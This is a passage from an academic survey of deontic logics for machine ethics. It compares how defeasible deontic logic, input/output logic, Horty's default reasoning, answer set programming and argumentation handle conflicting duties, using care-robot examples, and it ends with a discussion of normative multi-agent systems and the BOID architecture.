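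1. at least one strict or defeasible regulative rule for q applies, and
2. for every rule s against q, one of these holds:
   - s does not apply;
   - s is an obligation rule, and some applicable rule for q outranks it;
   - s is a defeater, and some applicable strict or defeasible rule for q outranks it.

(Oq may also be among the facts.) The last case is stricter than the one before it because a defeater for q can't overcome a defeater for ¬q. Both are permissions, and permission to do something does not conflict with permission to refrain.

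The rule that rebuts an objection can differ from the rule that started the argument. In Maher's platypus example, being a monotreme and having fur are reasons to class the animal as a mammal, while laying eggs and having a bill are reasons against. If the monotreme rule outranks the egg rule and the fur rule outranks the bill rule, the platypus counts as a mammal, even though no single rule outranks both opposing rules.

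If the test fails at a definite point, the prover records Oq as refuted, and the act ¬q is then weakly permitted. But if the only rule for an obligation has that same obligation as its condition, the prover loops and neither proves nor refutes it.

Governatori and colleagues prove that Oq and O¬q can never both follow, provided that the facts contain no such clash and the ranking has no circle. If both did follow, each applicable rule for q would have a stronger applicable rule against it, which would have a stronger one for q, and so on. With finitely many rules, this chain would eventually repeat a rule, so the ranking would contain a circle. For theories with strict rules, Neufeld and colleagues also require the strict rules and the facts to be consistent with one another. The conclusions therefore satisfy axiom D of standard deontic logic, even though it is not imposed on the norms.

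### Failing that, do something else

Many rules include a fallback, which Governatori and colleagues write with the operator ⊗. A rule with the conclusion Oa ⊗ Ob makes a obligatory and, if a remains undone, makes b obligatory as well. In their example, a contract requires a customer to pay an invoice within seven days, failing that to pay with 5% interest, and failing that to pay with 10%. The prover moves to a later item only after proving that each earlier one is obligatory and finding it unfulfilled, so if an exception cancels the first duty, the fallback lapses too.

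Statutes often combine a prohibition, a penalty and an exception. Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids anyone to engage in credit activities without a licence and sets a penalty of 2,000 penalty units. In defeasible deontic logic, the prohibition and the penalty form one chain, and a second, higher-ranked rule permits licence holders to engage in the activity.

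A designer could get the same obligations from separate rules, such as "if payment within seven days was obligatory and the customer did not make it, the customer must add 5%". The two approaches differ on who counts as having complied. Suppose a customer misses the first two deadlines and then pays with 10% interest. Under separate rules, the customer has broken two clauses of the contract, but under the single chain, the customer has complied to a lower degree. Governatori and colleagues prefer the second verdict for legal purposes. It makes sense for a contract that in effect sets a price for late payment, but less sense for a machine that leaks medical records and then sends the patient a notice. A designer who agrees should keep the rules separate.

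A companion operator, ⊙, ranks permissions. For example, the US Copyright Act entitles a copyright owner to actual damages or, instead, to statutory damages. Since nobody can violate a permission, the prover moves to the second option when it has refuted the first.

### A care robot and a doctor's request

Suppose a doctor asks a care robot for a patient's health data. Let d stand for "the robot discloses the data to the doctor" and n for "the robot notifies the patient". The robot has three rules:

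- r1: ⇒ O¬d ⊗ On (do not disclose; failing that, notify the patient)
- r2: emergency ⇒ Od (in an emergency, disclose)
- r3: consent ⇝ d (if the patient consents, the robot may disclose)

The designer ranks r2 and r3 above r1. The rules r2 and r3 point the same way, so they need no ranking between them.

| Situation | r1 | r2 | r3 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency, no consent | applies | discarded | discarded | O¬d |
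| Emergency | defeated by r2 | applies | discarded | Od |
| Consent | defeated by r3 | discarded | applies | neither Od nor O¬d |

In the first situation, r1 has no conditions and so provides an argument for O¬d. Rules r2 and r3 could counter it, but the facts include neither an emergency nor consent, so the prover discards both and concludes that the robot must not disclose. If the robot discloses anyway, O¬d still follows, and the fact d violates it. The prover can then move along the chain in r1 to n. No rule opposes notification, so On also follows.

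Governatori and colleagues count a duty as unfulfilled if its fulfilment is missing from the facts. That works for an invoice, since a customer with no recorded payment presumably hasn't paid. But for a prohibition on disclosure, the program has to record "the robot has not disclosed" as a fact. Otherwise, the prover will derive a duty to notify the patient of a disclosure the robot never made.

In the emergency, r2 provides an argument for Od. The only counter-argument comes from r1, which r2 outranks, so the robot must disclose. O¬d is not provable, because r2 supports Od and no rule for ¬d outranks r2. The duty to notify does not arise either, because r1 imposes it as a remedy for a forbidden disclosure, and this disclosure is not forbidden. A hospital that wants patients to be told about emergency disclosures would need a further rule, d ⇒ On.

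Consent has a weaker effect. Rule r1 again supports O¬d, but r3 now opposes it. Only a stronger obligation rule for ¬d could rebut r3, and there is none, so the prohibition fails. Nothing supports Od either, since r2 does not apply and r3, as a defeater, can't establish an obligation. So the robot may disclose the data or decline.

The defeater would have blocked the prohibition even without a ranking, because r1 would not have outranked it. The ranking matters if another rule has "disclosure is permitted" as a condition, because in the system of Governatori and colleagues, the prover can derive an explicit permission against an applicable prohibition only with a rule that outranks the prohibition.

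### How quickly a prover can answer

Maher proved that a program can compute all the conclusions of a propositional theory, one without variables, in time proportional to the number of symbols in it. The program repeatedly simplifies the rules by deleting each statement it has proved from their conditions and removing every rule that depends on a statement it has refuted. A rule with no conditions left provides an argument for its conclusion. Since the program deletes each occurrence of a statement at most once, the size of the theory limits the number of steps. Finding counter-arguments also takes little time, because only rules for ¬q can oppose q and the program can identify those rules from the start.

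Few logics of exceptions are this fast. Maher notes that in default logic, an older alternative, the corresponding problem is co-NP-hard even with simpler rules than those of defeasible logic, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Maher's implementation first translates rankings and defeaters into a larger number of ordinary rules, which keeps the growth linear but makes the start slow. Governatori and colleagues adapted the algorithm to obligations, permissions and fallback chains, and proved that it remains linear.

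The best-known prover for the logic is SPINdle, an open-source Java program. Lam and Governatori, in *The making of SPINdle*, report that it can handle theories with more than a million rules. SPINdle also logs whether each rule applied, was discarded or was defeated, so a person can trace a verdict back to the rules that produced it. Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, implemented the logic in answer set programming, a general technique for solving problems stated as rules.

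The linear-time result applies only to the last stage of the work, after someone has written and ranked the rules and supplied the facts.

### Where the ranking comes from

The logic does not favour r2 over r1 in the care robot's theory unless the designer ranks r2 higher. Some earlier systems automatically preferred the more specific rule, and Maher explains that defeasible logic replaced this preference with an explicit ranking. This gives the designer control, but the designer must also find each pair of rules that could clash and decide between them.

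The ranking also cannot show how much each rule weighs. A defeasible rule resembles one of W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, but if one rule outranks ten opposing rules, it defeats all ten together, no matter how serious they might seem to a person when combined.

A fixed ranking of duties has trouble when circumstances change which duty is stronger. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discusses Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, in which a robot called Speedy must obey orders and, with lower priority, protect itself. Speedy is expensive, which strengthens the law of self-protection, and its orders to fetch selenium from a dangerous place are poorly specified, which weakens the law of obedience. The two laws balance, and the robot circles the selenium endlessly. A designer using defeasible deontic logic could handle such cases by adding rules with narrower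 conditions and ranking those separately, but would have to foresee the cases.

A ranking that gives a bad verdict can be hard to repair. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) shows that it is NP-complete to determine whether a change in the ranking alone can remove a given conclusion. Checking a proposed new ranking is quick, but no known method can always find a suitable one efficiently. Sometimes no such ranking exists. Without an emergency or consent, for example, no ranking of the care robot's rules would lift the ban on disclosure, because no applicable rule opposes it.

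### When nobody has ranked the rules

Suppose the hospital adds r4 (refusal ⇒ O¬d), under which the robot must not disclose if the patient has refused disclosure. The designer forgets to rank r4 against r2, and a patient who has refused disclosure then has an emergency. Because neither rule outranks the other, the prover can derive neither Od nor O¬d, so disclosing and staying silent are both weakly permitted.

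Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, ask what should count as permitted in such a case, since another rule may depend on the answer. The options are that both courses are permitted, that neither is, or that the law has a gap. They choose the first. They reject the second on the grounds that legal systems have principles for resolving conflicts and so remain consistent, and the third on the grounds that a judge has to reach a decision.

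These are good reasons in a courtroom, where somebody then resolves the conflict. They apply poorly to a machine that filters out forbidden actions and then takes the highest-ranked action that remains. For such a machine, a conflict between two grave duties has the same result as no duty at all. The rules still distinguish the two cases, because in a conflict two applicable rules oppose each other and neither outranks the other. A careful designer would have the program check for this pattern and call a person when it appears.

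Without a verdict, any fallback duty is also lost. If each of the two promises about the meeting carried a duty to apologise for breaking it, and neither promise outranked the other, the prover would derive neither obligation, and so no duty to apologise. Anyone who thinks the disappointed friend is owed an apology will consider this a mistake.

The logic treats indirect conflicts differently. Governatori and Mullins describe a 1990 case about a company that planned to use two ships, the *Super Servant 1* and the *Super Servant 2*, for two contracts. The *Super Servant 2* sank, so the company could not perform both. It dropped one contract, and the court ordered it to pay damages. Neither "perform contract 1" nor "perform contract 2" negates the other, so Governatori and Mullins let both obligations stand, each with damages as its fallback. Whichever customer loses out then receives compensation,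 which seems right. But this means that whether a victim of a conflict is owed anything depends on whether the designer described the conflict as p against ¬p.

### Clashes hidden by wording

The care robot example worked because d meant only disclosure to the doctor in all three rules. A more natural draft would forbid "disclosing" in r1 and require "disclosing to a doctor" in r2. The prover would treat these as unrelated statements, so it would derive both that the robot must not disclose and that it must disclose to the doctor, without detecting a conflict.

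Governatori and Mullins discuss the same difficulty with a rule against lighting fires in a forest and another that obliges rangers to light their fires with a gas burner. Their remedy is a defeasible linking rule that if fires are forbidden and avoiding fires means avoiding gas burners, then gas burners are forbidden. This makes the clash explicit, so the ranking can settle it. The person or language model translating the norms has to notice that a link is needed. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model for the translation.

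Linking rules allow some of the inferences that inheritance allows in standard deontic logic. Because O applies only to literals here, the logic can't express "the agent ought to post the letter or burn it", so Alf Ross's paradox does not arise. But useful inferences are lost too. Lou Goble gives the example of a law against camping on public streets at any time. Someone who camped there on a Thursday night could hardly defend themselves by saying that the law doesn't mention Thursdays. John Broome replies that the camper has broken the ban on camping at any time, and that no separate ban for Thursdays is needed. Governatori and Mullins lean towards Broome, but they expect legal systems to let us infer the Thursday ban by default. A second law that permits camping on Tuesdays should then lift the ban for Tuesdays only.

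The basic language also lacks variables, so "No robot may disclose any patient's data to any visitor" has to become a separate rule for every combination of robot, patient and visitor. With a hundred of each, that makes a million rules. According to the documentation of spindle-rust, a recent version of SPINdle, this expansion can be exponential in the size of a rule's conditions. The prover's running time is still linear, but in the size of the expanded theory. If variables can range over infinitely many things, this guarantee no longer holds. Maher reports that a program can then list the conclusions, but may never determine whether a particular one will appear.

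## What other logics handle conflicting duties, and do they agree?

When two applicable rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, defeasible deontic logic derives neither duty. Other logics treat the conflict differently. Suppose two patients, Anna and Ben, call a care robot at the same moment from opposite ends of a ward. The robot has a duty to go to Anna if she calls and a duty to go to Ben if he calls, but it can't do both, and nobody has ranked the duties. Let a stand for "the robot goes to Anna" and b for "the robot goes to Ben".

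The robot has a third option, to stay in the corridor and help nobody, whereas someone who has promised both to attend a meeting and to stay away from it has only two.

In defeasible deontic logic, the designer has to make the conflict explicit by adding rules that Anna's call also counts against going to Ben, and Ben's call against going to Anna. The prover then derives neither Oa nor Ob, so the robot may stay in the corridor. Without the added rules, the prover derives both.

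A moral view that supports the first verdict is hard to find. The robot surely has more reason to leave the corridor when two people need help than when one does, which counts against defending the verdict on the ground that equal reasons cancel out, as equal forces do. The verdict makes better sense as a sign that the rules have not settled the matter.

### Norms as pairs

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000 because norms do not seem to be true or false, though people can obey, break or criticise them. Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen had raised this difficulty in the 1930s. In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2007) complain that deontic logicians still went on applying "not" and "or" to norms as if they were statements.

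In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (x, y), where x is a condition and y is what the norm requires under that condition. The simplest version produces obligations in three steps:

1. Take the facts and add everything that follows from them.
2. For every pair whose condition is now in the set, collect what the pair requires.
3. Add everything that follows from this collection.

Facts do not automatically become obligations. If a robot has broken a vase, the logic does not imply that the vase ought to be broken, whereas Loewer and Belzer's logic does. Stronger versions let an obligation trigger further norms, or allow reasoning by cases, where x is required given "p or q" if it is required given p and also given q.

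The third step makes everything obligatory if the collected requirements contradict one another, so in 2001 Makinson and van der Torre added a constraint. Their example has two norms for a cottage. It must have neither a fence nor a dog, and if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. The owner has a dog. Without the constraint, the obligations include having a fence, having no fence and having no dog. The constraint allows only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Here the only such set contains just the second norm, so the owner must put up a fence and a sign.

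*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) traces this constraint to Bengt Hansson's view that the facts are settled and nobody can undo them. The ban on dogs therefore disappears from the output, although the owner is still violating it. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) notes that such obligations remain in force in principle. A machine that records its violations would have to check the facts against the original norms separately.

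The wording of the norms also affects the result. If the designer splits the ban on "a fence or a dog" into two bans, there are two largest consistent sets of norms. One forbids a fence, and the other requires a fence and a sign. But if the unsplit ban is the only norm, an owner who gets a dog is no longer forbidden to have a fence. Makinson and van der Torre consider splitting every norm into its smallest parts in advance, but admit that this "looks suspiciously like hacking".

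For the two patients, the designer adds the constraint that the robot cannot do both a and b. The largest acceptable sets contain one norm each. The output of the first is a and everything that follows from it, and the output of the second is b and everything that follows from it. The designer can now combine the outputs in different ways:

- Joining them gives Oa and Ob, but not O(a ∧ b).
- Keeping only what they share gives O(a ∨ b), an obligation to go to one patient or the other.
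- Choosing one of them gives a single duty, but the logic offers no grounds for the choice.

The second option forbids the robot to stay in the corridor because "a or b" follows from a and also from b. This inference is also behind Alf Ross's paradox of the letter. Without this inference, the two outputs would share no requirements except logical truths, so a designer who rejects it because of the paradox needs another way to stop the robot from ignoring both patients.

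### Reasons as defaults

The American philosopher John Horty starts from reasons. In Horty's account, a reason is the premise of a default rule, such as "if Anna calls, go to Anna". A theory consists of facts, default rules and a ranking of the rules, which may be incomplete. To find out what an agent ought to do, we choose some of the rules, which Horty calls a scenario, and test every rule in the theory against it:

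- A rule is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in the scenario.
- It is conflicted if those facts and conclusions imply the opposite of its own conclusion.
- It is defeated if a triggered rule that ranks higher has a conclusion incompatible with its own, given the facts.

A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. Roughly, a scenario is acceptable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. There are four scenarios for Anna and Ben:

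| Rules in the scenario | Binding rules | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both | no |
| Anna's rule | Anna's rule | yes |
| Ben's rule | Ben's rule | yes |
| Both | Neither | no |

In the first scenario, each call triggers a rule and nothing blocks either rule, so leaving both out is a mistake. In the second, going to Anna prevents going to Ben, so Ben's rule is conflicted. Ranking Ben's rule above Anna's would remove this scenario, because Ben's rule would then defeat Anna's even though the scenario doesn't include Ben's rule.

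*Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes two ways of getting from scenarios to obligations. On the conflict account, an act is obligatory if at least one acceptable scenario supports it, so the robot ought to go to Anna and also ought to go to Ben. On the disjunctive account, every acceptable scenario must support the obligation, so the robot only has to go to one of them. Joining and intersecting the outputs of input/output logic gave the same two results. Horty's theory and input/output logic are closely related. Makinson and van der Torre proved that, if we read the pairs in input/output logic as default rules, the solutions of Raymond Reiter's default logic are exactly the maximal outputs of one version of input/output logic.

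The conflict account suits someone who believes in real moral dilemmas, because under it the robot fails in a duty whichever patient it helps. Brink (1994) defends the disjunctive view in *Moral conflict and its structure*. Brink accepts that some conflicts are insoluble, but holds that the only obligation is then to satisfy one or the other of the conflicting prima facie obligations.

Under both accounts, the robot must go to one of the patients, but the accounts differ on whether it owes the other an apology. If the hospital requires an apology for every broken duty, a robot that goes to Anna must apologise to Ben on the conflict account, but not on the disjunctive account, where it has broken no duty.

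*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) uses Horty's logic as a basis for artificial moral agents. The logic can also represent reasons for disregarding other reasons, such as an instruction telling a robot to ignore calls from a room under repair. In a talk summarised in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), the philosopher Aleks Knoks objects that Horty treats a reason we should disregard as if it had been cancelled. A call from the room may still be a good reason to go there, even if the robot must not act on it.

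### Penalties for broken duties

Answer set programming lets a designer assign penalties to violations. The designer writes rules, and a solver looks for sets of statements that satisfy the rules and contain only statements the rules support. Each set, called an answer set, is one possible solution. Violating an ordinary constraint rules a solution out, whereas violating a weak constraint only adds a penalty. Every weak constraint has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight of the violated weak constraints at the highest level, and considers lower levels only to choose among solutions that are still tied.

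Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints to encode several of the deontic paradoxes. Their encodings share a core that generates every combination of an act being obligatory or not, forbidden or not, and done or not. The core excludes solutions in which an act is both obligatory and forbidden, the agent omits an obligatory act, or the agent does a forbidden one. It also sets a penalty of 1, at the lowest priority level, for each obligation or prohibition, so that the solver does not add unnecessary duties.

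The designer then encodes each norm as a penalty at a higher level:

- **The letter.** There is a penalty if posting the letter is not obligatory. Both of the best solutions contain the duty to post it, and neither contains a duty to burn it. They differ only in whether the agent also burns the letter, and a further rule that nobody can do both removes the solution with the burning.
- **The choking child.** The penalty for not deriving the duty to help the child is at level 3, the penalty for the meal with a friend is at level 2, and a strict constraint says that the parent cannot do both. The one best solution contains only the duty to help the child.
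- **The cottage fence.** There is a penalty if a fence is not forbidden, and another if there is a fence and no duty to make it white. The seaside exception must appear in both constraints, because otherwise the program would require owners by the sea to have white fences.

The encoding thus separates an exception, which removes a penalty, from a contrary-to-duty obligation, which adds a second penalty after the first. But it shares a weakness with constrained input/output logic. The core excludes solutions in which the agent does something forbidden, so if an inland cottage already has a fence, no solution contains the prohibition on fences. The violation appears only in the total penalty, so a program that listed only the duties in the best solution would omit it.

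For Anna and Ben, we can set a penalty of 1, at level 2, for each duty that is not derived. The total penalty is 2 for going to neither patient and 1 for going to one of them, so there are two best solutions, one with a duty to go to Anna and one with a duty to go to Ben. Hatschka and colleagues read such a pair as representing a disjunction. However, a robot that requested only one solution from the solver would go to whichever patient was in the first solution found. If the penalty were 2 for ignoring Ben and 1 for ignoring Anna, the only best solution would be for the robot to go to Ben and commit the violation with the smaller penalty.

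The moral view behind this verdict is that duties have strengths we can measure and add. Adding strengths has an advantage over the ranking in defeasible deontic logic, where one rule can defeat any number of weaker ones. Hatschka and colleagues show how to weight three minor duties at k each and a major one at 3k, so that the three together equal the major one.

But a designer who uses numerical penalties must also compare every duty with every other. Giving two duties equal penalties makes them equally strong, which is different from leaving them unranked. Suppose Anna has also asked for a newspaper, and the designer gives this request a small penalty at a level between those of the core and the calls. The request breaks the tie, so the solver sends the robot to Anna. Many people would find it strange for a newspaper to determine which patient gets help. In Horty's logic, an unranked rule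 about the newspaper leaves the scenario for Ben as acceptable as before. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that all duties in their encoding are comparable, and that some normative systems may need incomparable solutions.

They also ran their encoding on Pac-Man, across 1,000 games. In a "vegetarian" version, the player may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. The player ate 0.001 blue ghosts per game, compared with 0.01 under the supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues built on defeasible deontic logic. It won 90.6% of games, compared with the supervisor's 94%, probably because it would lose a game rather than eat the blue ghost. Running time fell from 9.8 to 6.5 seconds.

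### Arguments that attack each other

Formal argumentation represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Phan Minh Dung published the standard theory in 1995. Its most cautious method, called grounded semantics, accepts every argument that has no attackers, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats this with the arguments that remain until nothing changes.

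Suppose the first argument is that the robot should go to Anna because she called. A second argument, that she pressed the button by accident, attacks the first. A third, that a nurse has just heard her shout for help, attacks the second. Nothing attacks the third argument, so we accept it and reject the second. The first then has no remaining attacker, so we accept it too. Alcaraz uses argumentation this way to determine whether a norm applies in a given context, since one argument may suspend a norm and another may reinstate it.

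When both patients call, the argument for going to Anna and the argument for going to Ben attack each other. The grounded method therefore accepts neither, and the robot has no duty to go to either patient. Preferred semantics, a less cautious method, selects the largest sets of arguments that do not attack one another and that counter-attack any argument attacking them. Here there are two such sets, one for each patient. If support from one set is enough to establish a duty, the robot has both duties.

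If we require support from every set, we get the disjunction "go to Anna or Ben", but only if we compare conclusions. Both sets support it, but one derives it from "go to Anna" and the other from "go to Ben", so they have no argument in common. A designer who accepts only shared arguments again gets no duty.

*A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations* (2016) builds its arguments from conditional duties. In most input/output logics, a duty carries over to every more specific situation, so "if Anna calls, go to her" implies "if Anna calls and the ward is on fire, go to her". If the implied duty clashes with another norm, the constraint has to deal with the clash afterwards. The 2016 framework does not permit this inference in general, so a more specific duty can take over.

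| Method | Duties when both patients call |
|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic, with the clash made explicit | none |
| Argumentation, grounded | none |
| Input/output logic, outputs joined | go to Anna; go to Ben |
| Horty's logic, conflict account | go to Anna; go to Ben |
| Input/output logic, outputs intersected | go to one or the other |
| Horty's logic, disjunctive account | go to one or the other |
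| Answer set programming, equal penalties | two solutions with one duty each |
| Answer set programming, unequal penalties | go to the patient whom it costs more to ignore |

The methods agree more than the table suggests. Most find the same two consistent options and differ only in how they derive duties from them. A designer who chooses among the methods takes a position on moral dilemmas, perhaps without noticing.

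### One prover for many logics

Comparing logics by hand is slow, and building a separate prover for each takes even longer. LogiKEy, a framework that Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre published in 2020, avoids this by defining many deontic logics inside a single logic, called higher-order logic. Higher-order logic can express general statements about properties and functions as well as about individual things.

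The method treats a sentence as a property of worlds. "The car is back by noon", for example, becomes the property that a world has if the car is back by noon there. The O of standard deontic logic then has a one-line definition, in which R(w, v) means that world v is acceptable from world w:

(Op)(w) = ∀v (R(w, v) → p(v))

This formula is the usual possible-worlds definition of obligation. To switch to a logic that ranks worlds, a designer replaces it with a formula about the best worlds in which a condition holds. The prover, Isabelle/HOL, stays the same. It includes Sledgehammer, which searches for proofs, and Nitpick, which searches for counterexamples. A researcher can enter Chisholm's four sentences under each definition and see whether the tools find a contradiction or a model in which all four are true. Ciabattoni and colleagues report that researchers have also encoded part of abstract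 argumentation in Isabelle/HOL.

The drawback of this flexibility is that no procedure can answer every question in higher-order logic, so a search may end without a result. Defeasible deontic logic without variables, by contrast, always allows a fast computation. Comparing logics in this way can show what each one implies, but not which one is morally right.

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) uses LogiKEy to compare four logics on 103 short reasoning problems, 47 of them typical of bioethics. In one problem, a patient who is confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal was not an autonomous decision, so the reason against treatment no longer applies and the reason for it remains. A language model translated each problem into logic, and Isabelle/HOL tried to prove the conclusion. If the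 proof failed, the model received the failed step and could revise the explanation, up to three times.

Standard deontic logic did best, with a valid explanation for 77.67% of the problems when the translator was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Ordinary first-order logic, which has no operator for obligation, did worst. This result does not show that standard deontic logic is a good account of conflicting duties, because in the fever case the written explanation removes the conflict before the prover starts. Farjami and colleagues also found that the richer deontic logics were more prone to syntax errors, so part of the difference comes from how well the language models could write the formulas.

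### Priorities from precedents

All of these logics give a clear verdict once somebody supplies a priority. *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), by Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty, proposes a way to obtain priorities modelled on the common law, in which judges decide particular cases and later judges must respect those decisions. Many people can contribute decisions in response to particular circumstances, and no one has to write a complete ranking in advance. Canavotto has discussed a robot childminder as a possible application.

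The proposal relies on Horty's "reason model" of precedent. A case lists the factors that favour each side, the decision, and the reason for it, which is one or more of the factors on the winning side. The decision implies that this reason outweighs the opposing factors in the case, both all together and in any smaller selection, and that adding factors for the winning side to the reason does not change this. A new decision is acceptable if the priorities it implies do not contradict the existing ones.

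This could settle the question that the designer of the care robot in the previous section forgot, which was whether an emergency outranks a patient's refusal to have data disclosed. Suppose that the hospital's staff decide two cases:

| Case | For disclosure | Against disclosure | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | emergency; the patient's own doctor asks | refusal | disclose | emergency |
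| 2 | emergency | refusal; psychiatric notes | withhold | psychiatric notes |

The first decision ranks an emergency above a refusal. It does not bind the staff in the second case, because the psychiatric notes are a new factor against disclosure. Their decision there ranks the notes above an emergency, which is consistent with the first priority. If a third case involves only an emergency and a refusal, the robot must disclose. If the patient's own doctor asks for psychiatric notes in an emergency, the earlier decisions do not settle the matter, because the second case involved no such request.

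For this to work, each case needs a recorded reason as well as an outcome. If the staff in the first case had given "an emergency in which the patient's own doctor asks" as their reason, the third case would still be undecided. Somebody also has to describe every case in terms of factors, and each factor must always favour the same side. That is a strong assumption in ethics, where a patient's youth might count for disclosure to a parent in one case and against it in another. The robot also has to recognise an emergency. Canavotto and Horty discuss vague terms like "emergency" in a 2023 paper on "open-textured" predicates.

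Earlier models also required decisions to be consistent, which is hard for a busy hospital to achieve. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* drops this assumption and shows that conflicting precedents can still constrain new decisions in a sensible way. Rotolo (2025) rebuilds case-based reasoning inside defeasible deontic logic and also allows for conflicting or incomplete cases. Neither approach guarantees that the precedents are good. A hasty first decision binds later decision-makers unless someone has the authority to overrule it, as a higher court does.

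Precedents cannot help the robot choose between Anna and Ben if their calls are alike in every relevant respect. A nurse who sent the robot to Anna could give no reason except that she had called, which is equally true of Ben. The only priority the robot could learn from this decision would be to put Anna before Ben.

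## How do obligations work among several agents?

The care robot that had to choose between Anna and Ben was the only machine on its ward. Two robots could answer both calls, but the hospital would have to decide which robot goes to whom and what happens if one doesn't follow the rules.

A normative multi-agent system is a group of agents subject to shared norms. The norms belong to an organisation or environment, such as a hospital or a road network, rather than to any one agent's program. A new robot can join a hospital ward, work under its norms and leave without changing them. Each agent can follow or break a norm, and some may have the authority to change it. Alcaraz notes that norms can also emerge from repeated interaction. For example, robots that keep meeting in a corridor might all come to pass on the left without anyone having written a rule.

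Most software does not represent norms explicitly. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes an easy explanation, which is that programmers already write programs to behave ideally, so a program must never break a rule, just as it must never fail. But it argues that autonomous agents can violate obligations, and that an agent facing conflicting norms has to drop some of them.

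### Preventing violations or punishing them

Suppose a hospital keeps one lift for emergencies, and delivery robots ought not to use it. The hospital can program the lift not to open for them, which makes a violation impossible. Or it can let the lift open for them, watch it with a camera and fine any robot caught on camera.

Whether the fine deters a robot depends on its size and the chance of detection. Suppose a robot that maximises its points saves time worth 10 points by taking the prohibited lift, and the camera catches one trip in four. With a fine of 30 points, the expected loss is 30 × ¼ = 7.5 points, so the robot takes the prohibited lift. With a fine of 50 points, the expected loss is 12.5 points, so it waits for the ordinary lift.

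Now a nurse gives the robot blood for a patient who is bleeding heavily, and a fast delivery is worth 100 points. The locked lift stops the robot, but the fine doesn't, because 100 points far exceed 12.5. The hospital would presumably be glad of the violation.

Prevention is rigid because the designer has to foresee every good reason for an exception, and the lift has to recognise each one before it opens. Sanctions leave room for exceptions that nobody foresaw, but they come too late for a patient whose stretcher had to wait. They also have no effect on a robot whose program ignores fines, and the hospital has to pay for the monitoring. Complete monitoring would also be unwelcome. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) point out that the law does not pursue every violation, and ask who would buy a device that reported all of its user's offences.

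Setting the penalties is also difficult. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, describe a self-driving car with three equally short routes. On the first, it fails to stop for crossing pedestrians. On the second, it enters a no-entry street and later exceeds the speed limit by 20 miles per hour. On the third, it enters the same street but keeps to the limit. An earlier planner for emergencies ignored the rules and treated the routes as equally good. Tummala and Inclezan instead give each violation a penalty of one to three points. The second route receives 6 points and the third receives 3. The first also receives 3, unless the car runs a red light as well. On this scale, endangering pedestrians is no worse than entering a no-entry street, and they go on to refine the penalty for failing to stop.

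A simple barrier can work well if the forbidden step is easy to identify. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of people who each sent an AI agent to help place a joint food order. Blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning them did. An agent rarely needs to order before reading its messages, so the barrier took away little flexibility.

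### Obligations, intentions and desires

A designer who lets agents violate obligations also has to decide how much weight to give an obligation relative to an agent's other reasons for acting. The BOID architecture of Broersen and colleagues has separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. In BOID, obligations are motives that come from outside the agent, desires are its own motives, and intentions are decisions it has already made.

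Each component contains conditional rules. The program starts with the agent's observations and applies all the belief rules it can. It then applies one rule from the next component in the agent's order of precedence, returns to the belief rules, and repeats this until no more rules apply. It skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts one it has already accepted, so earlier components tend to take priority over later ones.

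Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 orders. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires or obligations override its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. They call an agent "social" if its obligations come before its desires and "selfish" if its desires come first. An agent whose intentions come directly after its beliefs is "simple-minded" or, more favorably, "stable".

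The table applies the six orders to three of their examples, each taken separately:

- **Weekend.** The agent ought to visit its mother-in-law but intends to go to a conference.
- **Smoking.** The agent wants to smoke in its office, where it ought not to.
- **Hotel.** The agent intends to go to a conference and wants to stay in a luxury hotel. If it goes to the conference, it ought not to stay in one.

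| Order | Weekend | Smoking | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | conference | no | ordinary |
| BOID | visit | no | ordinary |
| BODI | visit | no | luxury |
| BIDO | conference | yes | luxury |
| BDIO | conference | yes | luxury |
| BDOI | visit | yes | luxury |

The BODI agent counts as social, yet it stays in the luxury hotel. Its duty to avoid such hotels applies only if it goes to the conference, and the program reaches the intention to go only after accepting the desire for luxury. By then the duty contradicts that desire, so the program skips it.

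Part of the remedy is to compare complete outcomes before committing to one. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work by Frank Dignum and others, in which Al owes Bob one task and Chris another but cannot do both. If Al does not intend to do Bob's task, he ought to tell Bob. Even if the task is trivial, failing to tell Bob would make Al seem unreliable, and comparing only the two tasks would miss this. The full BOID architecture therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions, and another component selects one.

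*A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) likewise defines types of agent by how they resolve such conflicts. But ranking whole components is crude. If a delivery robot's deliveries count as desires, a strictly social robot will let even a trivial corridor rule delay a delivery of blood. BOID also models only one agent, and other agents affect it only through the norms and commitments they impose on it.

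### The Jiminy advisor

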